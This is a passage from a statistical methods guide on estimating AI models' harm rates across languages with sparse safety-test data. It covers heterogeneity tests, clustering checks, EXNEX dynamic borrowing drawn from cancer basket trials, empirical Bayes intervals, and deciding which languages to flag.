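If all *k* subgroups have the same true rate, Q is about *k* − 1 on average and approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. For five subgroups, the average is 4, and a value above 9.49 is significant at the 5% level.

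The five non-English languages in Gaikwad's table have an observed variance of 0.00027, compared with a sampling variance of 0.0011. Q is therefore 4 × 0.00027/0.0011, or about 0.95 using the unrounded variances. The p-value is 0.92, so there is no sign that the languages differ.

This doesn't show that the languages are equal, because a test this small would miss many real differences:

| True spread between languages | Chance of a significant result |
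|---|---|
| 2 points | 14% |
| 3 points | 26% |
| 5 points | 57% |

If four languages had a true rate of 9.3% and the fifth had 20%, the test would detect the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 130 prompts per language, or about 1,800 per language if the rates were 1% and 2%.

An interval for the spread is more informative than the p-value. Here the 95% interval runs from 0 to 3.3 points. At the upper end, most languages would have rates between 3% and 16%, so one could be five times as risky as another. An evaluator should decide beforehand how much spread is acceptable and call the cluster homogeneous only if the whole interval is below that limit. This interval would meet a limit of 5 points but not one of 2.

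Even that conclusion would apply only to the judge's labels, because uneven judge errors can hide a real difference. Accounting for shared prompts, with the correlation of 0.25 used in earlier examples, raises the upper end of the interval to 3.7 points.

A small test can easily make groups look alike when they differ. *LSR* reports that safety degraded consistently across harm categories, but it used only 14 prompts per language. If those prompts were split evenly between just two categories, the difference between their observed rates in one language would have a standard deviation of about 27 points, so one category could be much worse than the other and the test could miss it.

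Larger tests can reject homogeneity decisively. For the six low-resource languages in the table of refusal rates, Q is 282 for Qwen, 147 for Gemma and 253 for Llama, against a threshold of 11.1. With enough prompts, the test will also reject homogeneity when the differences are too small to matter, which is another reason to look at the spread.

The evaluator should run this test on prompts that were not used to form the clusters. A clustering method groups languages with similar observed rates, so each cluster will look homogeneous on the same data even if the true rates within it differ. One solution is to form the clusters with half the prompts and test them with the other half.

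The coefficients need to be tested as well as the averages. For the five contextual coefficients, Q is 2.7 (p = 0.61). But even if the true coefficients had a spread of 1 in log-odds, the test would have only about a 38% chance of giving a significant result.

### Refit the clusters on resampled prompts

A second check is whether the same clusters appear when the set of prompts changes slightly. The evaluator resamples whole prompts, each with its translations, and repeats the entire fit, including the choice of penalty, several hundred times. They then record how often each pair of languages shares a cluster. A pair that shares a cluster in 95% of the fits is grouped more stably than one that does so in 55%.

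Suppose the only choices for Gaikwad's table are to separate English from the other five languages or to merge all six. The modified BIC separates English if the other five have at least 29 unsafe responses in total. They had 35, but resampling would bring the total below 29 about one time in eight if responses were independent, or one time in five with a design effect of 2.

These figures understate the uncertainty about English. All the English responses were safe, so every resample gives English a rate of 0%. If the true rate were 1%, a new set of 75 prompts would have a 53% chance of producing at least one unsafe response. One unsafe response would have been enough to merge all six languages in the original fit.

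The problem is clearer with the invented seventh language. Its five responses are all safe, so every resample of them is too. Whenever English has its own cluster, the method therefore puts the seventh language there as well, and the pair looks extremely stable only because there is so little data.

Resampling also doesn't test how the analyst's choices affect the results. Zhang and colleagues estimated the prompt–language gaps in their item response model on two halves of the data, and the estimates had a correlation of 0.90. Across random seeds, 90 of the 100 largest gaps were the same. But when they replaced English with another reference language, only about 55 of the 100 were the same on average. An evaluator should therefore vary the reference language, the penalty and the definition of an unsafe response as well as the prompts.

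### Simulate data from the fitted model

A posterior predictive check tests whether the fitted model could plausibly have produced the observed data. The evaluator draws parameters from the posterior distribution many times and simulates a full table of results from each draw. They then compare a feature of the real table with the same feature in the simulated ones.

The check should compare the real table with simulated ones on a feature that the model might get wrong. For complete pooling, which assumes that all six languages share one rate, a natural choice is whether any language has no unsafe responses. With a uniform prior on the rate, only about 2% of simulated tables have such a language, but English has no unsafe responses in the real table, so complete pooling fails the check.

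The cluster of five languages passes a similar check. With a common rate of 9.3%, the simulated gap between the highest and lowest counts averages about 6 unsafe responses, and the real gap is 3. This check has the same weakness as the heterogeneity test, because many models with unequal rates would also pass it. It is also lenient, because it uses the same data to estimate the parameters and test the fit.

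Evaluators should check whether the model reproduces the features that matter for the final report, such as the highest rate in each domain or the number of prompts that fail in several languages at once. A model can match every language's average and still get these features wrong.

### Hide results and try to recover them

The most direct check is to hide most of a well-tested language's results, repeat the whole analysis, and compare the new estimate, which borrows from other languages' data, with the full result. The evaluator then repeats this for other languages and other random selections of prompts.

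The table below shows an extreme version in which all 75 results are hidden for one language at a time. The estimate for that language is the combined rate of the other non-English languages.

| Hidden language | Full result | Borrowed estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0 points |
| Swahili | 10.7% | 9.0% | 1.7 points |
| Bengali | 10.7% | 9.0% | 1.7 points |
| Yoruba | 9.3% | 9.3% | 0 points |
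| Tagalog | 6.7% | 10.0% | 3.3 points |
| English | 0% | 9.3% | 9.3 points |

Borrowing gives an average error of 1.3 points for the five non-English languages, compared with the roughly 13 points expected from a direct estimate based on five prompts. For English, borrowing is much worse than using five English prompts, which would have given exactly 0%.

The full results have a standard error of about 3.4 points per language, so this check can reveal a large error, like the one for English, but can't show that a method is accurate to within a point or two.

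The refusal rates from *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* allow a stricter test, because each rests on 572 prompts. If an evaluator estimates each low-resource language's rate as the average of the other five, the typical error is 16 percentage points for Qwen, 11 for Gemma and 15 for Llama. A direct estimate would be about as accurate with 8 prompts for Qwen, 16 for Gemma and 9 for Llama. For these models, the average of the other languages is useful when a language has almost no results, but an evaluator with results from 30 prompts in that language should trust them more than the average.

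The hidden languages should resemble the ones that need estimates. Most well-tested languages are also well-resourced, and a method that accurately predicts the harm rate in French from Spanish and Italian results may still fail on Igala. When only a few low-resource languages have enough results, testing one or two more of them thoroughly may help more than adding a few prompts in every language. The evaluator should check the largest error as well as the average, since one bad estimate can have little effect on the average when most of the others are good.

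### Repeat the analysis on another model

A grouping that reflects lasting properties of the languages should reappear when the evaluator tests another model. Across the six low-resource languages, refusal rates had a correlation of 0.49 between Qwen and Llama, −0.02 between Llama and Gemma, and −0.34 between Qwen and Gemma. Six languages give only rough correlations, but clusters from one of these models would be a poor guide to another. Amharic had the lowest refusal rate in Qwen and Llama, for example, but the third highest in Gemma.

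If the clusters reappear, the evaluator should repeat at least part of the test with new translations and a different judge. Otherwise the models may agree because they were all tested with the same faulty prompts or scored with the same faulty labels. The family pattern in Migone's results has this problem. Having native speakers read a sample from the highest- and lowest-risk groups would help tell these explanations apart.

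Clusters that appear in only one model can still be real, since developers train their models on different languages and safety data. An evaluator can use them for that model if they pass the other checks, but should repeat the clustering for the model's next release.

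## Borrow less when a subgroup looks different

Checks can show that English doesn't fit with the other languages, but neither main approach handles this well. Partial pooling pulls English toward the common mean by the same rule as every other language, while clustering either separates it completely or merges it with the rest. Dynamic borrowing is a compromise that reduces the pull on a subgroup when its results disagree with the others. Researchers have used it mostly in cancer trials and, more recently, in educational testing.

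### A probability of belonging

Neuenschwander, Wandel and colleagues (2015), in *Robust exchangeability designs for early phase clinical trials with multiple strata*, proposed the best-known version, EXNEX (exchangeable–nonexchangeable). Each subgroup has a probability π of belonging to the shared distribution. Otherwise it keeps a prior of its own:

log-odds of subgroup *j* ~ Normal(μ, σ) with probability π

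log-odds of subgroup *j* ~ Normal(*m*ⱼ, *s*ⱼ) with probability 1 − π.

The model estimates μ and σ from the data, but the evaluator fixes *m*ⱼ and *s*ⱼ in advance. The results then update the probability of belonging:

updated π = π × *E*/(π × *E* + (1 − π) × *N*),

where *E* is the probability of the subgroup's results under the shared distribution and *N* is their probability under its own prior. The final estimate averages the two separate estimates using the updated π. Unlike a language in a cluster model, a language that leaves the shared distribution doesn't have to join any other group.

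To work this out for English, suppose the shared distribution has a mean of −2.47 (the log-odds of 7.8%) and a standard deviation of 0.5. The separate prior has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2, so it puts 95% of its probability on harm rates between 0.2% and 81%. The starting value of π is 0.5. A full analysis would also estimate the shared distribution, but fixing it keeps the calculation simple.

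The probability of 0 unsafe responses in 75 is 1.3% under the shared distribution and 15.2% under the separate prior, so the probability that English belongs to the shared distribution falls from 50% to 8%. Its estimated rate would be 4.0% if it belonged and 0.9% if it didn't, which gives a weighted average of 1.2%. The earlier moment calculation for partial pooling gave 4.5%.

The next table applies the same priors to other results. The last three rows are invented.

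| Result | Probability of belonging | Plain shrinkage | EXNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 0 of 75 unsafe | 8% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Swahili, 8 of 75 | 74% | 9.6% | 9.9% |
| A riskier language, 15 of 75 | 43% | 15.8% | 18.0% |
| Seventh language, 0 of 5 | 53% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Seventh language, 2 of 5 | 38% | 11.6% | 24.4% |

EXNEX barely changes the estimate for Swahili, which resembles the other languages, but it removes most of the shrinkage from the estimate for English. After five safe responses, the seventh language's probability of belonging to the shared group is almost unchanged. If two of the five responses are unsafe, its membership is still uncertain, but EXNEX estimates a harm rate twice as high as plain shrinkage does.

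The estimates still depend on the priors. With a starting π of 0.9, the estimate for English rises to 2.3%. A vaguer separate prior can also increase borrowing. If its standard deviation is 10 instead of 2, it assigns little probability to any moderate result. The language with 2 unsafe responses in 5 then has a 65% chance of belonging with the other languages instead of 38%, and its estimate falls from 24% to 21%. An evaluator who picks a very wide prior to be cautious may therefore borrow more.

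A subgroup can also resemble the others in one respect and differ in another. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* lets a patient group share information about a drug's toxicity, its efficacy, both or neither. *A Bayesian Phase I/II basket design with robust information borrowing* (2026) includes a component that shares information about how toxicity changes with dose but not about the baseline risk. Similarly, a model of harm rates could use data from other languages to help estimate the effect of contextual prompts in English, while estimating English's overall harm rate separately.

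### Small groups in cancer trials

A basket trial tests a treatment on several cancer types, called baskets, which usually share a genetic mutation but start in different organs. Some baskets are very small. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* (Daniells, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2023) describes a vemurafenib trial that planned for 13 patients in each basket but enrolled only 7 with anaplastic thyroid cancer. Because the cancers share a mutation, a response in one is some evidence about the others, but that evidence can mislead. *Bayesian Methods for the Analysis of Early-Phase Oncology Basket Trials* (2020) reports that in the MyPathway trial, response to the same pair of drugs differed greatly between tumour types with the same genetic feature.

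In *Bayesian hierarchical modeling of patient subpopulations*, Berry, Broglio and colleagues (2013) made the case for borrowing with simulations of four patient groups. They started from designs with 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a drug that works. With a hierarchical model, power rose to at least 98% in every group when the drug worked everywhere. When the drug worked nowhere, the trial needed 4 to 7 fewer patients per group than without borrowing. But when the drug worked in only one group, power in that group fell to 65%. They also acknowledged that borrowing could raise the false-positive rate, the chance of declaring the drug effective in a group where it fails.

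Freidlin and Korn (2013), in *Borrowing Information Across Subgroups in Phase II Trials*, objected that there are too few groups to tell whether the model should borrow. Estimating the between-group spread from six languages is difficult for the same reason, and adding more patients to each group doesn't solve the problem. The hierarchical model did not work well in their simulations, but they thought simple pooling might still be useful when there was a strong reason to expect similar results across groups.

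Chu and Yuan (2018), in *A Bayesian basket trial design using a calibrated Bayesian hierarchical model*, measured how large the problem could be. They simulated trials of a drug in four cancers, with up to 30 patients per cancer and a 20% response rate where the drug fails. They set each method's cutoff to give a 10% false-positive rate when the drug fails in all four. The table shows each method's power when the response rate is 35% in every cancer, and its false-positive rate for one cancer where the drug fails when the response rate is 45% in the other three.

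| Method | Power, drug works in all four | False positives in the one failing group |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | 70–73% | 10% |
| Hierarchical model, original prior | 97% | 55% |
| Hierarchical model, half-normal prior | 95% | 49% |
| Calibrated hierarchical model | 80–82% | 12% |

A bad prior can't fully explain the high false-positive rate. The original prior for the spread strongly favoured values near zero, which encouraged borrowing, but changing it only reduced the rate from 55% to 49%. Daniells and colleagues found rates of up to 42% with a much wider prior.

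Chu and Yuan's calibrated model calculates the spread from the heterogeneity statistic, Q in the earlier test, instead of estimating it. The formula was tuned on simulated trials. Borrowing is strong when Q is small and drops to almost none as Q grows. Reduced borrowing protects the failing group, but a single unusual group can nearly eliminate borrowing for all the groups. In Gaikwad's table, Q is 0.95 for the five non-English languages and 8.7 with English included, so the other five could lose the benefit of pooling if English is added. The protection is also weaker when differences are moderate. When the drug produced response rates of 30% in three groups and 20% in the fourth, the calibrated model's false-positive rate was 20%.

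EXNEX can set one group aside and keep borrowing among the rest. Daniells and colleagues compared it with other methods in simulations of five baskets with 13 patients each, again calibrated to 10% false positives when the drug worked in none of them. When the drug worked in only one basket, the false positive rate in the others was 16.9% for the plain hierarchical model and 11.8% for EXNEX. When the drug worked in four of the five, EXNEX's rate in the remaining basket was 16.1%, much lower than the hierarchical model's but still above the intended 10%.

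Daniells and colleagues reduced the error further by basing each basket's starting π on how closely its results match the others'. Their modified version also excludes a basket from borrowing if its observed rate differs from every other basket's by more than a cutoff. With a cutoff of zero, the highest false-positive rate in the main simulations was 11.2%. When the drug worked everywhere, this version had a power of 89.8%, compared with 92.2% for standard EXNEX and 88.0% for separate analyses, so it lost most of the power gained by borrowing.

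That exclusion rule would be a poor fit for languages with unequal numbers of prompts. With a cutoff of zero, a language can borrow only if another language has exactly the same observed rate. In Gaikwad's table, Hindi matches Yoruba and Swahili matches Bengali, but the rule would exclude Tagalog for a difference that is probably chance. It would also exclude English until the seventh language, with 0 unsafe responses in 5, was added and gave English an exact match. A rule for harm rates has to account for how precise each rate is.

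Borrowing is hardest when a single group fails, and it performs better on average across many cases. Daniells and colleagues also ran 20,000 simulated trials in which they drew each basket's true rate at random from a low or a high range. Separate analyses reached the right conclusion about all five baskets in 57.6% of trials, the plain hierarchical model in 63.1% and EXNEX in 63.6%. EXNEX had a false-positive rate of 3.2%, compared with 5.0% for the hierarchical model and 2.3% for separate analyses. The case for borrowing therefore depends partly on how often the evaluator expects a group to differ from the rest.

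*How to optimize dynamic borrowing in basket trials* (Sauer, Ritz and Kieser, 2026) shows with a counterexample that no design is best in every scenario. The paper recommends defining a utility function that scores a design by its correct and incorrect decisions, and tuning the amount of borrowing to maximise it. One version of the function imposes a huge penalty if the false-positive rate reaches 20% in any group in any scenario considered, so a good average can't make up for a high rate in one group.

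Few trials use these methods, even though software is available. Sauer and colleagues cite a recent review that found only 12 trials with dynamic borrowing between their arms. Boehringer Ingelheim's *Bayesian Hierarchical Models for Basket Trials* (2026) fits the plain model, EXNEX and a combination of the two. *Signature program* describes a programme of real basket trials that clustered cancers by historical response rates and then applied hierarchical models. An evaluator could similarly cluster languages by results from an earlier version of a model, although clusters can change between versions.

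### Test scores in nearly empty cells

Cancer trials rarely have more than ten groups, while educational surveys have many more, ranging in size from two students to tens of thousands. The US national school assessment, NAEP, doesn't publish an average for any group with fewer than 62 students in the sample, so a state's results often leave out its smallest ethnic groups.

*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (Yavuz and Kaplan, 2026) compares two ways to estimate those averages. The standard model gives each state its own overall level but assumes ethnicity, disability and other characteristics have the same effects everywhere. The dynamic model lets every effect vary between states and estimates a separate spread for each effect. That spread determines how much the model borrows across states when estimating the effect.

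They tested both models on simulated students, once with ten states that resembled the national pattern and once with ten that didn't. The table gives the average error in points, on a scale where students' scores have a standard deviation of 40.

| Average students in cell | Similar states: standard | Similar states: dynamic | Dissimilar states: standard | Dissimilar states: dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
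| 3 or fewer | 6.8 | 19.3 | 8.5 | 22.3 |
| Over 3, up to 10 | 5.8 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Over 10, up to 30 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| Over 30 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 5.2 |

The standard model had smaller errors everywhere in the similar states. In the dissimilar states, the dynamic model had smaller errors once a cell averaged more than ten students. The dynamic model's 95% intervals contained the true average 93% of the time in both sets of states, while the standard model's contained it 72% of the time in the similar states and 50% in the dissimilar ones.

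Yavuz and Kaplan explain that heavy pooling did well for the nearly empty cells in the first row largely because of how they built the simulation. They had placed the true averages of those cells near the overall average, which is where pooling pulls the estimates. They had also made the simulated effects the same in every state, as the standard model assumes. We can't expect harm rates to follow these patterns. The emptiest cells usually belong to low-resource languages, which had the most unusual rates in several of the studies described earlier.

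Yavuz and Kaplan then used real mathematics scores from PISA 2018, an international test of 15-year-olds. They split students in 78 countries into natives, first-generation immigrants and second-generation immigrants, which made 234 cells. Among countries with enough students to measure it, the gap between natives and first-generation immigrants ranged from 96 points in favour of the immigrants to 91 points in favour of the natives. In cells with 30 students or fewer, the average 95% interval was 109 points wide for direct estimates, 79 for the dynamic model and 6 for the standard model. The dynamic model's interval overlapped the direct one in 97% of these cells, compared with 34% for the standard model.

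Wide intervals can overlap even when the estimates differ substantially, so the 97% overlap shows that the dynamic model's estimates are consistent with the thin data, but not that they are right. In cells with more than 500 students, where the direct estimates are precise, the dynamic model's interval overlapped the direct one only 33% of the time. This may be partly because the direct estimates used survey weights and the models did not.

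An ordinary hierarchical model in which every effect could vary between countries gave almost the same results. The improvement therefore came from letting the effects vary, and the prior for dynamic borrowing added little. With 78 countries, there were enough data to estimate the spreads. An evaluator with six languages could use the same structure, for example with one spread for language levels and another for the contextual effect, but both estimates would depend largely on the priors.

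### Finding the worst subgroup and measuring it

Most clinical trials also report a drug's effect in 10 to 30 overlapping subgroups, such as men, women and patients from Asia. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* compared ways to shrink these estimates in two sets of simulations, one with 25 subgroups and one with 15. Overall, every shrinkage method had a typical error 8% to 43% lower than that of the direct estimates, but no method was best throughout.

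In the one subgroup where the drug did nothing, however, shrinkage increased the typical error from 0.20 on the log scale for direct estimates to between 0.22 and 0.31, because it pulled the subgroup's estimate toward the benefit seen elsewhere. Yet shrinkage made this subgroup easier to identify, since it had the worst estimate in 63% to 67% of simulated trials with shrinkage and only 51% without it. This is probably because shrinkage pulls the estimates for small, noisy subgroups more strongly toward the average, so those subgroups are less likely to have the worst estimate by chance.

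In the second set of simulations, direct estimates identified the weakest subgroup 70% of the time. Models that shrank estimates for one patient characteristic at a time identified it 77% to 79% of the time, and models that handled all characteristics together reached about 90%. The one-at-a-time models reached 87% to 89% once they also adjusted for patients' other characteristics, so that adjustment explains most of the gap between the two kinds of model. The equivalent for harm rates is to account for the mix and difficulty of prompts before comparing languages.

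In a lymphoma trial, shrinkage reversed the apparent direction of a new drug's effect in low-risk patients. The direct hazard ratio was 1.17, which means that the disease progressed or patients died somewhat faster on the drug, though the interval was wide (0.63 to 2.19). Every shrunken estimate was between 0.68 and 0.89, which suggests benefit. Nobody knows which is right, but a reader who saw only the shrunken estimates wouldn't know that the subgroup's own data suggested harm. A shrunken harm rate can hide a warning in the same way, even when it helps the evaluator decide which language to examine first.

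### When a missed danger costs more than a false alarm

The basket-trial problem also arises in safety testing if we count a safe response as a success. An unsafe language tested alongside three safe ones is like a cancer group that doesn't respond to treatment alongside three that do. The serious mistake is to pull the unsafe language's estimate toward the safe majority and judge that language safe.

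The error rates themselves don't carry over to harm testing. Chu and Yuan's response rates of 20% to 45% provide much more information per test than harm rates of a few percent, so harm data will correct unsuitable borrowing more slowly. Trial designers can also set their cutoffs using a drug that works nowhere as the reference case, while a safety evaluator first has to decide what harm rate is acceptable.

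Suppose the limit is 15% and the evaluator can run only five prompts in a new language. The next table uses the priors from the English example and compares a dangerous language (true rate 40%) with an ordinary one (true rate 7.8%).

| Method | Dangerous language estimated below 15% | Ordinary language estimated above 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimate | 8% | 33% |
| Plain shrinkage | 91% | Less than 0.1% |
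| EXNEX | 34% | 5% |

Plain shrinkage flags the dangerous language only if at least four of the five responses are unsafe. EXNEX flags it if at least two are unsafe, and the direct estimate flags it if at least one is.

The best method depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous language than to raise a false alarm. If one language in ten is dangerous, EXNEX avoids about 25 false alarms per 100 languages compared with direct estimates, but misses an additional two to three dangerous languages. The direct estimate is therefore the better screen if missing a dangerous language is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm. That seems likely in safety testing, where a false alarm usually means running and labelling another 50 prompts. A cancer trial can't recruit more patients with a rare disease so easily, which is one reason trial statisticians accept more borrowing.

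An evaluator who needs a single figure can also choose one that accounts for which error is worse. If understating a harm rate by a point is four times as bad as overstating it by a point, the best figure is the 80th percentile of the posterior distribution instead of the mean. After 2 unsafe responses in 5, the 80th percentile is 39% with EXNEX but only 15% with plain shrinkage. Plain shrinkage almost rules out high rates in advance, and choosing a cautious percentile can't make up for that.

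*Assessing efficacy in important subgroups in confirmatory trials* (Best, Price and colleagues, 2021) suggests a useful check called a tipping-point analysis, which combines a prior based on the other patients with a weak prior centred on no effect and finds how much weight the first needs before the drug appears to work in the subgroup. For the language with 2 unsafe responses in 5, the EXNEX estimate drops below 15% only if the starting probability that it belongs with the other languages is at least 89%. Someone who wants to clear that language would have to justify a starting probability that high without relying on the five responses.

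None of these methods can react to a difference the judge doesn't record. If the judge catches only half of the unsafe responses in the dangerous language, EXNEX clears that language 74% of the time instead of 34%.

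## State the uncertainty and decide what to report

Partial pooling, clustering and EXNEX each produce a single figure for the seventh language, such as 7.4%. In a published table, that figure would look as reliable as a rate estimated from hundreds of prompts. Before anyone relies on it, the evaluator has to show how uncertain it is and how much it depends on data from other languages.

### Right on average, wrong for one language

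The partial-pooling model gives each estimate a 95% interval of ±1.96√(*wv*). For the languages with 75 prompts, that is ±4.0 points, compared with about ±6 for a direct estimate. Statisticians call this an empirical Bayes interval because the model estimates the common mean and the spread from the data and then treats them as known.

If the true rates follow the assumed distribution, these intervals have about the right coverage on average across languages. Coverage for a particular language depends on how far its true rate is from the common mean. The next table shows this for a language with 75 prompts, with the mean fixed at 7.8% and the spread at 2.7 points.

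| True harm rate | Coverage, partial pooling | Coverage, Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | over 99% | 95% |
| 10% | 98% | 95% |
| 15% | 45% | 95% |
| 20% | 6% | 94% |

Hoff (2022), in *Coverage Properties of Empirical Bayes Intervals*, explains that coverage can fall arbitrarily close to zero for a group far from the others, and that such groups are often of most concern. Older remedies widen the interval or use a bootstrap to allow for uncertainty in the estimated mean and spread. They can restore average coverage but don't guarantee coverage for an outlier.

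Robust empirical Bayes intervals have the same limit. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (2020) constructs intervals that keep their average coverage even if the true values don't follow a normal distribution. Rosenman, Dominici and Miratrix (2023) adapted them to medical data in *Empirical Bayes Double Shrinkage for Combining Biased and Unbiased Causal Estimates*. Their method combines estimates from a randomised trial with those from a larger but possibly biased observational study, then shrinks the result toward zero. They tested four versions on samples from a trial of hormone therapy's effect on heart disease.

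With 8,000 patients in 30 subgroups, the intervals were 51% to 56% as long as those from the trial alone. But in the worst-covered subgroup, they contained the true effect 9%, 25%, 44% or 48% of the time, depending on the version. The lowest coverage was 71% to 85% with 15 subgroups and at least 91% with ten or fewer. Rosenman and colleagues report that average coverage met the 95% target, but their table of averages is identical to another table in the paper, so one is probably a copying error. An average can also hide such a failure, since one subgroup with 9% coverage lowers the average over 30 by less than 3 points.

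Hoff, building on a 1963 paper by Pratt, describes intervals that borrow information from other groups and still keep 95% coverage in every group. A 95% confidence interval contains all the values that a 5% test does not reject. Pratt's method uses outside information to choose tests that are likely to reject wrong values, while keeping each test's error rate at 5%. If the outside information is misleading, the interval gets longer but its coverage doesn't change. In a survey of radon levels in 82 Minnesota counties, each county's interval used information from the other counties. These intervals were shorter than the direct ones in 77 counties, and the direct intervals were 30% longer on average. The coverage guarantee assumes normally distributed measurements, so a version for harm rates would need tests designed for small counts.

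An interval can also describe the wrong quantity. Some empirical Bayes intervals are for the average true rate among all languages with a given result, such as 0 of 5. That interval shrinks as the evaluator tests more languages, but an interval for the seventh language can't keep shrinking unless the evaluator runs more prompts in that language.

### Intervals after clustering

The evaluator used the same counts to choose the clusters and to estimate their rates. The interval of 6.8% to 12.7% for the five-language cluster covers error in the rate but not the possibility that some languages were put in the wrong cluster.

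Suppose English's true rate is 5% and the other five languages have the results in Gaikwad's table. In 2% of tests, English would have no unsafe responses, and the modified BIC would put it in its own cluster, with an interval of 0–4.9%. In nearly all other tests, the criterion would merge English with the other languages, and the interval would start at 5.8% or higher. The "95%" interval would therefore never contain the true rate. The same is true of any true rate between 4.9% and 5.8%.

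One remedy is to refit the clusters on resampled prompts, as in the earlier stability check, and use the middle 95% of each language's refitted rates as its interval. No resample contains an unsafe English response, so for English the evaluator should simulate new counts from a rate above zero, such as the partially pooled 4.5%.

Another remedy is to average over the possible groupings. In the earlier calculation with two groupings, English had about a 93% chance of being in its own group. If the evaluator ignores the other 7%, the upper end of English's 95% interval is 4.7%. Including that possibility raises the upper end to 8.5%, because English might share the other languages' higher rate. *Bayesian Rank-Clustering* applies this approach to rankings. Its sampler repeatedly redraws the grouping along with the other parameters, so the evaluator doesn't have to fix the number of clusters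 or choose a penalty.

The simplest remedy is to form the clusters with half the prompts and estimate their rates with the other half. This widens the intervals. With 0 unsafe responses in 37, English's upper limit would be 9.4% instead of 4.9%. Splitting protects only the estimate of each cluster's overall rate, so a language in the wrong cluster still gets the wrong rate. Five prompts are too few to split.

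### How many languages are above the limit?

Readers of a safety report often want to know how many languages exceed some limit and which is the worst. Shrunken estimates are a poor basis for either answer because they vary less than the true rates. Each estimate differs from the mean by *w* times the observed difference, so the variance of the estimates is

*w*²(τ² + *v*) = *w*τ²,

which is smaller than τ² whenever *w* is below 1. Direct estimates have the opposite problem. As *Estimating treatment-effect heterogeneity across sites, in multi-site randomized experiments* (2024) points out, they can differ substantially even when the true effects are similar.

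Suppose an evaluator tests 100 languages with 75 prompts each, and the true rates have the mean and spread estimated from Gaikwad's table. The numbers above a limit of 12% would be roughly:

| | Standard deviation | Languages above 12% |
|---|---|---|
| True rates | 2.7 points | 6 |
| Direct estimates | 4.1 points | 15 |
| Shrunken estimates | 1.7 points | 1 |

Constrained Bayes estimates keep the average of the shrunken estimates and stretch the differences between them until their spread matches the expected spread of the true rates. Thomas Louis proposed them for normal means in 1984, and Ghosh gave a general version in 1992. In this example, the weight on a language's own result rises from 0.43 (*w*) to 0.65 (√*w*). English's estimate falls from 4.5% to 2.7%, and the estimates for about six of the 100 languages exceed 12%. The expected squared error for a single language is 21% higher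 than with ordinary shrinkage, but about half that of the direct estimate. *Design-Conditional Prior Elicitation for Dirichlet Process Mixtures* (2026) applies the same correction when the number of clusters is uncertain.

Shen and Louis added ranking to the problem in 1998 with the triple-goal estimate, which aims to estimate individual values, their ranks and their overall distribution. The method first estimates the distribution of all the true rates and takes as many evenly spaced quantiles from it as there are languages. It then orders the languages by their average rank across the posterior draws and assigns the quantiles in that order, lowest first. Lee (2026), in *The Geometry of Informativeness*, cautions that this doesn't make the estimate the best possible for all three aims at once.

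Pooling can also change the ranking, as it did in the *Toxoplasma* study. The seventh language ties with English as the safest by direct estimates but falls between Tagalog and Hindi by shrunken estimates. Neither ranking shows how uncertain the language's position is.

Posterior draws can show how likely each language is to be the worst. For each draw, the evaluator ranks all the languages and records which one is worst. *Using Empirical Bayes Methods to Rank Counties on Population Health Measures* uses posterior samples to rank US counties. In the partial-pooling model for Gaikwad's six languages, Swahili and Bengali each have about a 28% chance of being the worst, and Hindi and Yoruba each have about 19%, so a report that names Swahili as the most dangerous language would probably be wrong.

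For a decision about one language, the most useful figure is the exceedance probability, the posterior probability that its harm rate is above the limit. Adding these probabilities across languages also gives the expected number above the limit, which would be about six in the example of 100 languages. For the seventh language and a limit of 15%, the probability depends heavily on the model:

| Method | Chance that the rate exceeds 15% |
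|---|---|
| Partial pooling of rates | 0.2% |
| Partial pooling of log-odds, spread 0.5 | 4% |
| EXNEX | 7% |
| Its own five responses, uniform prior | 38% |

The evaluator can use this probability to decide whether to flag the language. If missing a dangerous language is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag the language when the probability exceeds 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 10, the cutoff is about 9%, so the evaluator would not flag the language at EXNEX's estimate of 7%. With *r* = 20, the cutoff drops to about 5%, and the evaluator would flag it.

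### Report a range of priors

When several priors are reasonable, the evaluator can report the results for all of them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called HIP-LLM, which groups related tasks, such as two kinds of coding problem, and partially pools their success rates. One prior describes the average success rate in a group, and another describes how similar its tasks are. The evaluator gives a range for each setting of these priors instead of a single value. The method fits many combinations of values from these ranges and reports the lowest and highest results.

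Changing the prior for the average mostly moved the estimates up or down, while changing the prior for similarity mostly changed the width of the range. In one simulation, the true success rate was 58.6% and each kind of task had 100 to 1,000 results. With the correct task weights, the posterior medians ranged from 57.4% to 58.2%. The widest combined 90% interval was 54.5% to 61.0%, slightly wider than HiBayES's 54.6% to 60.1%.

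The range of medians did not contain the true rate in any of the three simulations, two of which used less accurate task weights. The combined 90% intervals contained it in all three. A range of medians shows how much the prior matters, but it doesn't include sampling error, so an evaluator who reports only that range would make the estimate look too certain.

In the same check for the seventh language, increasing the spread in log-odds from 0.1 to 1.0 lowers the most probable estimate from 7.7% to 5.9%, but raises the probability that the rate exceeds 15% from almost zero to 10%. A prior that allows more variation gives more weight to the five safe responses, but it also makes an unusually high harm rate more plausible. The evaluator should therefore check both the estimate and the probability of exceeding 15% under each prior.

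Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also convert failure rates into the chance of completing a series of tasks without a failure, which may be easier to interpret. If the seventh language's harm rate is 7.4%, the chance that ten independent harmful requests all get safe responses is 46%. That chance would be 79% at the lower end of the language's 95% partial-pooling interval (2.3%) and 26% at the upper end (12.5%).

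### Decide where to test next and when to stop

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, use earlier results to choose each new test. They repeatedly run prompts from a fixed set to estimate how many have a success rate above a threshold. For each prompt, let γ be the current probability that its success rate is below the threshold. The prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count, and this contribution is largest when γ is one half. The algorithm calculates how much one more response from each prompt is expected to reduce that variance, runs the prompt with the largest expected reduction, and updates that prompt's γ.

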